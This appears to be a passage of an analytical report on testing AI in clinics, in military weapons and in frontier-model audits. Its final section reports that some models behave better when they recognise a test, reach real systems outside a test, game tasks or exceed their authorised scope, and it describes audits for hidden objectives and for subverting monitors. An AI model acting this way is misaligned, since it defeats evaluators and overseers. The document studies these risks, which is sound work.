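The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, neutral in 4.0%, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

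Most of those 716 decisions must have been about good advice, because the panel had doubts about the advice in only 82 cases. Officers ignored all of the advice in 232 cases, so in many others they must have followed part of it and, in the panel's view, wrongly left out the rest. Under-reliance was therefore much more common than over-reliance.

The panel may have been too harsh, since it judged from records while the officers had seen the patients. One officer in the first study complained that prescribing injections triggered red alerts even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Njeri told NPR that she finds the advice helpful about half the time, though it is seldom wrong.

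A 4.2% rate of unsafe advice is low for a single alert but adds up across a clinic network. Towards the end of the first study, about 35% of visits produced an initial red alert. At these rates, Penda's 400,000 annual visits would include roughly 6,000 with unsafe advice in a red alert. The review also doesn't count cases where the tool wrongly showed green.

In the review of the first version, Agweyu and colleagues found that officers had at least partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations, although they changed their notes in only 38% of all visits. Some of those recommendations may have matched what the officer already intended, so the adoption rate may overstate how often the advice changed decisions. The review confirmed that no patient was harmed as a result.

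*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this filtering more directly in Nigeria. In two clinics, 21 health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but they were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their testing and treatment closer to the physician's.

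Clinicians in ordinary practice therefore seem to be poor at telling good advice from bad, as they were in the experiments with planted errors. Coaching them to act on more alerts would get them to follow some of the good advice they now ignore, but it could also make them accept more bad advice. To find out, Penda would have to track both how often officers reject alerts that reviewers consider wrong and how often they leave red alerts unresolved.

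### How many patients a trial needs

The trial's planners assumed that AI Consult would halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, and aimed for 9,000 patients. The failure rate without the tool was 2.0%, as assumed, although Agweyu and colleagues partly blame the imprecise result on a lower rate than expected. The weak assumption was that advice alone could prevent half of all failures.

A standard approximation shows how quickly a trial grows when the expected benefit is smaller or the outcome rarer:

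$$N \approx 2 \times \frac{1.5}{0.9} \times \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *N* is the total number of patients, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual level of significance. The trial's planners adjusted by 1.5 because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, and by 0.9 because researchers lose touch with about one patient in ten. The difference between the rates is squared, so a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect a difference half as large.

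| Effect the trial should detect | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Treatment failures fall by half, from 2% to 1% | 7,700 |
| Treatment failures fall by a quarter, from 2% to 1.5% | 36,000 |
| Deaths and hospital admissions fall by a quarter, from 0.37% to 0.28% | 200,000 |
| Treatment failures fall by a quarter in a high-risk group, from 10% to 7.5% | 6,700 |

Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Recruiting 200,000 patients at the trial's pace would take nearly five years.

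Rare harms are just as hard to rule out. The trial recorded 33 deaths and hospital admissions, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. But if a tool harms none of *n* patients, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For the 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group, that is about one in 1,600, or about 250 cases of harm a year across Penda's visits. The paper's summary calls the tool safe, but its discussion says the trial was too small to show this for rare harms. Unlike the mammogram trial, this trial also had no limit set in advance on how much worse the results could be and still count as acceptable.

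### Measuring decisions or measuring health

Serious outcomes are so rare that researchers might judge such tools by clinicians' decisions instead. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out that many patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, so even much better decisions may barely change outcomes. The tool also influences decisions directly, and researchers need far fewer patients to compare them.

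The weakness of this approach is that reviewers usually judge decisions from written notes, which can be misleading. In the Nigerian study, academic physicians who read the notes preferred the plans that health workers had revised with the model's help, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. The evidence from laboratory tests was mixed, since the model's advice led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but add unnecessary ones for urinary infections and anaemia. These health workers had less training than clinical officers and used a different tool, so AI Consult may do better. But the Kenyan evidence for better decisions comes mostly from notes, and the decisions that researchers could count changed little.

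Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of care. In Penda's first study, patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). A clinic that measured success by how few patients sought care elsewhere might reward officers for prescribing needless antibiotics.

A better compromise would be to check decisions against evidence from outside the notes, such as a laboratory test or a second examination of the patient. Trials could also focus on high-risk patients, such as very sick infants, among whom failures are common enough to count. As the table shows, a trial of about 6,700 such patients could detect an effect that would otherwise require 36,000 ordinary patients. The result might not apply to healthy adults with colds, but they also have less to gain or lose.

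Clinics have good evidence that AI Consult improves records, but so far no evidence that it makes patients healthier. It costs about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so a clinic might reasonably use it while continuing to check for harm. Clinics would have to do most of that checking themselves, because Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the product was outside its remit.

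### A model replaced before its results appeared

GPT-4o was already out of date when the trial finished. Six days after the last patient enrolled, OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reported that a newer model, o3, scored twice as high on the company's own health benchmark. The trial's results came out eleven months later. It is also unclear which version of GPT-4o was tested. The trial began in April, but the trial's paper describes a "May 2025 release", so either the model changed during the trial or the date is a mistake.

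Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better and call their results a benchmark for one point in time. But better advice would have a limited effect, because officers left much of the existing advice unused. A new model might also raise alerts more or less often, which could undo Penda's work on the thresholds.

Penda designed AI Consult so that it could swap in another model without rebuilding the rest, so changing the model is easier than updating approved medical software. As a cheap first check, Penda could run a new model in shadow mode, have physicians compare its alerts with the old model's, and reset the thresholds before any officer sees the alerts. It would then need a short randomised comparison to learn whether officers respond better to the new alerts than to the old ones.

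## Military systems: operator training and operational testing

American missile crews trusted their system too much in 2003, unlike clinicians in Kenya, who often ignored good advice from their software. The US Army had taught the crews to trust Patriot, a radar-guided system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq that year, Patriot units destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

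Patriot used rule-based automation, not machine learning. Engineers wrote the criteria, including an object's flight profile and whether it answered an electronic request to identify itself, and a computer applied them. This made the rules far easier for engineers to inspect than a neural network. That did not help the crews, because their training didn't cover the situations in which the rules gave wrong answers.

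### How Patriot mistook two aircraft for missiles

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the loss of a Tornado in the early hours of 23 March 2003. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's radar displayed it as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar signals) coming straight at them. The system sent an identification request and received no reply, so the crew fired in self-defence.

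The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including these:

- **Broad criteria.** Engineers had based the rules on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not on the threat from Iraq, so a descending Tornado fitted them.
- **Failed identification.** The Tornado's equipment for answering such requests had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used.
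- **Isolation.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.
- **Training.** Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats, but not on recognising false alarms.

According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley, the engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the incidents, gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two figures may describe different parts of the engagement. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because Patriot would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the crew had followed the rules of engagement, and US investigators reached the same conclusion, according to *Probe Says Tornado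 Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Commanders then added a human check. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this check failed. Electromagnetic interference caused the system to show a missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because Patriot was in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for the false missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, gives a simpler account, in which Patriot classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

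A *Washington Post* article reposted by the AI Incident Database reports that the official investigation attributed the shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. His view is persuasive, because the same order would not have launched a missile in Patriot's other mode, which requires an operator to authorise each engagement.

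### What earlier tests had shown

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriot, like Amsterdam's welfare model, had to pick out a few real targets among many harmless cases. It shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,000 sorties, but two of the 11 engagements by US units (18%) killed friendly aircrew.

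The Defense Science Board noted that the identification equipment had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley found that a series of operational tests had also shown Patriot misclassifying objects. Developers did not fully correct this in the software, and the findings were not incorporated into training or tactics.

The Army's tests had found that the system made misclassifications. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for them, but its testers never checked whether they could. When tests revealed human errors, officials tended to call them training problems that could be fixed later, and most were never fixed.

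Patriot's operators were also poorly prepared. Control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley says the Army became overconfident after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War and reduced both the experience of its crews and their training.

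The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added oversight of decisions to fire. But Hawley reports that crews still fired on friendly aircraft far too often when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006. The test unit had completed its scheduled training without reaching the required standard. Ten years later, he wrote that courses were not much longer and that similar incidents still happened in tests when events did not follow the script. He argues that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

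### The traceability principle and Directive 3000.09

In February 2020, the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI, including traceability. Under this principle, relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates. Methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be transparent and auditable.

The principle combines understanding with auditability, but "appropriate" does not specify what operators need to understand. A Patriot operator needed to know that a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder could look like a missile, but not how the radar software was written. Records alone would not have helped, because the Army already had test reports describing the problem and still needed somebody to turn them into training.

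Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets more specific requirements for autonomy in weapons, whether or not they use machine learning. The weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must go through realistic developmental and operational testing, and operators must be trained to use them. The technology and its data sources must be transparent to the relevant staff, who must be able to audit and explain them.

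Senior officials must also approve most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, before development and again before use. One exception covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or very large attacks. A system like Patriot would probably qualify, although the testing and training requirements would still apply.

According to Hawley, automated air defences were required for about 20 years to be under "positive human control", a term nobody had clearly defined. Officials would say they had met the requirement even if that meant little more than having someone at the controls. A requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" could be met just as loosely unless testers measure whether people catch the system's mistakes.

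The directive governs weapons, so it largely leaves out software that only recommends targets to a commander. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a political declaration that covers military AI more broadly and that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and guard against automation bias.

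### Developmental and operational tests

Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specification, while operational testing checks whether it works for the people who will use it in war. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, 2005) described the question in operational testing as how well a unit equipped with the system can accomplish its missions. The Patriot examples in the last row are illustrative.

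| | Developmental test | Operational test |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Engineers and specialists | Ordinary crews |
| Opponent | Prearranged targets | An adversary trying to defeat the system |
| Conditions | Controlled | Noise, fatigue, bad weather, jamming and broken equipment |
| What it might ask about Patriot | Does the software recognise a ballistic missile? | Will a crew that has lost its data link hold fire on a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder? |

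Congress created the test office in 1983 so that someone independent of a weapon's buyers would assess it. The armed services run the tests, while the office approves the plans for major programmes and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. A major weapon normally cannot go into full production until the tests are complete and the office has reported.

The 3/*n* rule for rare harms in the Kenyan trial also applies to weapons tests. To show that Patriot would shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,000 sorties, testers would need about 60,000 sorties with no such error. They could not fly that many, so they would have to simulate most of them. In 2005, DOT&E said that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. But simulations can leave out failures that nobody has thought of, such as a false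 track caused by interference.

An expert test crew can make a system look safer than it will be in an ordinary unit. If the crew has barely learned the new equipment, testers can't tell whether its mistakes come from the system or from poor preparation. Hawley says inadequate preparation of test crews is one of the most common reasons operational tests fail. He also found that testers in the 2006 Patriot test regarded the operators' performance as secondary to the hardware and software.

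These tests also often come too late. Hawley notes that most serious evaluation takes place just before a major programme decision, when the design is nearly finished and little time or money remains to change it.

### Whether knowing about AI leads to better judgement

A general education in AI could give operators just enough knowledge to make them trust it too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* on 9,016 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

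Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. They were told that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

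The researchers scored each person's background in AI from two quiz questions, how much they had heard about AI, and their experience of programming and using AI products. They then estimated how often people with different scores would change their answer after receiving AI advice:

| Type of background | Lowest score | Peak, in between | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
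| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn explain the pattern by the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. People who know nothing about AI may distrust it, while those who have read about its successes may trust it without knowing how it fails. Experts know that it can be useful and when to check it. If this explanation is right, a short course that mainly demonstrates what a system can do may leave operators worse prepared than no course at all.

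The experiment only partly supports this idea. Participants who changed their answers were not necessarily over-relying on AI, because the advice may have been right. The researchers did not randomly assign people to learn about AI, so other differences between the groups could explain the curve. The evidence is most limited at the top of the scale, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 out of 1 and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

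Participants also found the task very hard, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice, regardless of how much they know about AI.

Trained crews differ from these participants in ways that could make them either more or less cautious. They know their own equipment, whereas the survey measured general knowledge of AI. They also have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens. A general quoted by Hawley described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The survey participants did not have to fear a missile strike if they rejected the advice, and no commander had told them to trust the system.

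### The same test with West Point cadets

Later work by Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin suggests that military personnel may perform this task differently from the public, although Horowitz and Kahn had earlier argued that there was no reason to expect this. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

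In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by AI in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for civilians. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for background, trust in AI and practice scores, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in roughly 45% of trials. That result is doubtful. The researchers say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the analysis includes 1,592 trials, and the civilians would have received only about 1,560 pieces of AI advice in total in the easier rounds. The analysis therefore seems to include cases where the AI agreed with the participant. Someone who kept a correct answer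 that the AI had confirmed would then count as having rejected its advice.

The lower rate of following wrong advice is more convincing, but it does not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets had a stronger AI background and were much better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice, compared with 52% for the civilians. They also took part three years later, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The study provides no evidence about enlisted soldiers or experienced officers. As with the trained doctors in Lahore, nobody randomly assigned the participants to training.

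The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged confidence. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets were relying on a label. That is sensible if "extensively tested" reflects honest results, but if it does not, well-trained operators may be especially easy to mislead.

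### A smaller test office and a faster timetable

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. The department said the office had redundant functions that the law did not require, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The services still run their own operational tests, so the cuts mainly reduce independent oversight.

According to Hawley, when the Army asked to release the new Patriot software after the 2006 test, it mostly ignored the human errors and poor training that the test had exposed. Independent oversight matters because an organisation that wants to use a new system has a reason to play down bad results. A smaller independent office will have less time to read the services' data and challenge their conclusions.

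The department's January 2026 AI strategy prioritizes speed, on the grounds that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as intended. It calls for the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also sets up a board that can waive requirements not imposed by statute. These could in principle include requirements in Directive 3000.09, which is departmental policy. In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues still cited the directive's 2023 version as US policy on human oversight.

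Commanders already use AI on a large scale. The Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, an Army corps used it before 2026 to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that once took hours or days, and helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. These figures cover speed and staffing, but not how often the recommendations were wrong or how often people caught the errors.

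Language models raise further questions because they can recommend whole courses of action. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models act for eight invented nations in a simulated conflict. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, and no human commander reviewed their decisions. An operational test would have to give a current model to a real staff, with an opponent feeding it false information, and record which bad recommendations the staff accepted.

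### The case for and against faster fielding

The best argument for adopting systems quickly is that people may die before a useful system is approved. Patriot's operators could not have done every step of a ballistic missile interception by hand, and Hawley accepts that a large missile attack requires a high degree of automation. A country may also lose soldiers or a war if its rivals adopt better systems first.

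Rejecting a machine's output can also be deadly. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result. More caution about automation would not have prevented the shootdown.

Supporters of faster fielding can also cite Hawley's criticism of late testing. If soldiers try a system while engineers can still change it, they may discover problems that years of paperwork would not reveal. Penda's developers, for example, learned when alerts were useful by watching clinicians use them.

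But testing a system early is different from relying on it early in combat. Patriot had been in service for about 20 years when it shot down the Tornado, and years of apparent success had made the Army trust it more. Those years did not correct the fault, because the conditions that exposed it were rare and nobody acted on the earlier warnings. A military AI system may also face an enemy who studies its weaknesses and waits for a good moment to exploit them.

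Fast updates also make training harder. Operators learn when to doubt a system by seeing it fail, and a new model may fail in different situations. If the model changes every few months, crews could be relying on lessons that no longer apply. The 30-day target is much easier to justify for office work, where someone can correct a bad draft, than for targeting, where a mistake may be irreversible.

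The evidence favours starting tests sooner rather than making them shorter. A unit could receive a new model within 30 days and run it in shadow mode during exercises, while an independent team records its errors and builds them into the crew's training. Commanders would start using the model's recommendations in combat only once ordinary crews had shown that they could reject the wrong ones in the time available. In an emergency, commanders might use them sooner, but they would at least know which errors their crews had not yet learned to catch.

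## Outside audits and pre-release tests of frontier AI models

The commercial models that the Pentagon wants to deploy within 30 days of release come from a handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These companies test each new model before release and often bring in outside evaluators. Depending on the results, they may make the model refuse some requests or postpone the release.

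Frontier models are hard to understand, audit and test. Even their developers can't fully explain why a model gives a particular answer. Their uses are also open-ended. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of teachers who plan lessons with the same model that programmers use to write software. New versions arrive within months, so by the end of a trial as long as MASAI, which took nearly five years, hardly anyone would still be using the model it tested.

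Evaluators don't have an agreed standard to test against either. Someone testing an AI that reads mammograms can count the cancers it misses. But Vadlamani and colleagues say that much research on the safety of general-purpose models assumes people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it.

Some researchers say the tests can establish little. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well. She said the results get less accurate as evaluators move from a single model to several that act on their own and interact. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it is very difficult to learn much from a test about any setting other than the one tested.

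### What different kinds of access can reveal

In early 2024, outside evaluators of the leading models mostly sent them inputs and read the outputs, according to Casper and colleagues. This method doesn't let evaluators examine the parts of a system separately. A chatbot may combine a model with filters that block dangerous questions and answers. If the chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, the evaluator can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter, which matters if someone later gets past the filter. Diakopoulos adds that evaluators need access to the weights to check whether further training would undo the model's safeguards.

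Researchers can measure how much access helps auditors by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim and gave four teams different access to it. As with the errors planted in the Lahore trials, the researchers knew what was wrong, so they could judge the teams' results. In an ordinary audit, an auditor who finds nothing can't be sure whether the model is sound or the search was too limited.

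A current audit at OpenAI shows how much can depend on access. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will check. Each requires different evidence:

| Claim | What an auditor would need |
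|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data, and copies of the model saved during training |
| Demanding tests do not produce subversion | The model, and enough computing power to run new tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally | Records of internal use |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind any subversion | The model's written reasoning, and the system that monitors it |

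With access only to outputs, Apollo could test the second claim but would have to rely on OpenAI's word for most of the others. Breaking "safe" down into claims like these also partly makes up for the lack of a standard, because it is clear what evidence would disprove each one. But an audit based on these claims can miss a danger that none of them covers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

People with the most access to an AI system tend to be the least independent. In a table of typical arrangements, Vadlamani and colleagues list full access for a company's own teams, partial access for trusted outside auditors, and access only to outputs for independent researchers.

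In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outsiders access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised something similar. These "embedded" evaluators work inside the company, so they can follow a model through training and talk to the people building it. By mid-November, the two companies had made these arrangements, among others:

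| Evaluator | Company | Task | Access and terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access similar to Anthropic's risk teams, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | A narrow review that needs approval before publication |
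| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with selected models and records |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts | Saved copies of the model, its attempts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
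| Goodfire | OpenAI | The model's internal calculations during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

The details of METR's work at Anthropic come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR, SecureBio and Transluce are nonprofits. METR evaluates the capabilities and risks of frontier models, and SecureBio specialises in biological threats.

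These evaluators can see far more than outsiders could in 2024. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it commissioned tests in areas including deception, hacking and laboratory planning. But in those tests, evaluators mainly examined a model that was nearly ready for release. METR can now search the records of a training run for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, and it chooses what to look for within limits agreed with OpenAI.

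Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the evaluators' tasks are very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

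OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Its caution is understandable in a first attempt, but the limits on conversation are a serious weakness. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people. An employee can tell an evaluator which documents matter, or that the most important test was never run.

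### Looking inside the model

Goodfire's work at OpenAI uses interpretability methods, which try to identify what a neural network's internal calculations represent. Heat maps don't show this. Casper and colleagues expected such methods to give stronger assurance about a model's knowledge and abilities, and to help developers find the source of a fault.

According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs. Checking models during training avoids the late evaluation that Hawley criticised in weapons testing. A developer who finds a fault at that stage can still change the data or the rewards.

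However, the main readers of Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less independent evidence than an audit whose main purpose is to publish a verdict. The test for interpretability, as for the heat maps shown to doctors, is also whether it helps people catch faults they would otherwise miss.

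### Four days to test a model

Even good access is of little use if evaluators have too little time. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then received only four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

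Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expects this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power, since an evaluator who refuses the terms doesn't get to see the model.

SecureBio at least published how little time it had, so readers can discount its findings accordingly. Casper and colleagues had asked auditors to state what access they had, and auditors should also state how much time they had. Embedded evaluation should ease the shortage of time because evaluators can start long before the release date. But it won't help groups that stay outside the company, and those groups may be the most willing to criticise it.

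### Models that recognise a test

A frontier model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour.

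Krywko describes a related experiment that Transluce reported in August 2026. The researchers gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but when the person seemed to work for an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer models do not, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

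This undermines one argument for audits that use only outputs. In 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argued that such audits have the advantage of faithfully showing how a system would behave in practice. That is true of Smart Check, which gives the same application the same score whoever submits it, but not of a model that behaves differently when there are signs of a test.

Recognition can also make a worse model look safer, as these invented figures show. They assume that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it does in real use:

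| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves in real use | 2% of tasks | 3% of tasks |
| Recognises a test | 20% of the time | 90% of the time |
| **Misbehaves in tests** | **1.6% of tasks** | **0.3% of tasks** |

The last row is the first multiplied by the share of tests that the model doesn't recognise. The newer model misbehaves more often in real use but looks about five times safer in the tests. More tests of the same kind would only measure the misleading 0.3% more precisely.

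Chiodo proposes sampling how models behave when they don't detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't let evaluators anticipate new problems. Both are right, because sampling and testing have different purposes. Evaluators can use records of real use to check whether tests were misleading, but only after people have started relying on the model. OpenAI's internal use of unreleased models offers a middle course, because it is real work that happens before the public gets access. Apollo is due to examine that use.

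More realistic tests would give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, but in 2026 several developers disclosed that models under test had reached real systems outside the test.

Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, told NPR that evaluations are still among the best evidence available about whether a model is safe. Mallen believes there is now fairly strong evidence that current models, when they game a task, are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. A bad result is more informative than a good one, because a model that recognises a test would normally hide a fault. The exception is when a model breaks a rule because it has worked out that the situation isn't real.

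### A test result that stopped a release

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model to the public in October 2026. In September it shelved the release after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

The decision shows that test results can outweigh a developer's commercial interest in releasing a model. It is weaker evidence for outside audits, because OpenAI ran the tests itself and alone decided how to respond to the results. The public can't tell how badly a model has to perform before OpenAI withholds it, or whether OpenAI would still withhold one if a competitor were about to release something better.

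Outside evaluators can't stop a release, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on development decisions. A developer could give the findings more influence by announcing beforehand which ones would delay a release. Amsterdam had set goals of fewer investigations and less bias, which made it harder to continue the pilot when it missed them.

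### The accord and the law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. OpenAI says its four embedded evaluators help it meet this commitment.

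The signatories met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date.

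The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies settle the standards the auditors are supposed to check. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies also said it was important to develop standards for auditing these controls, and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

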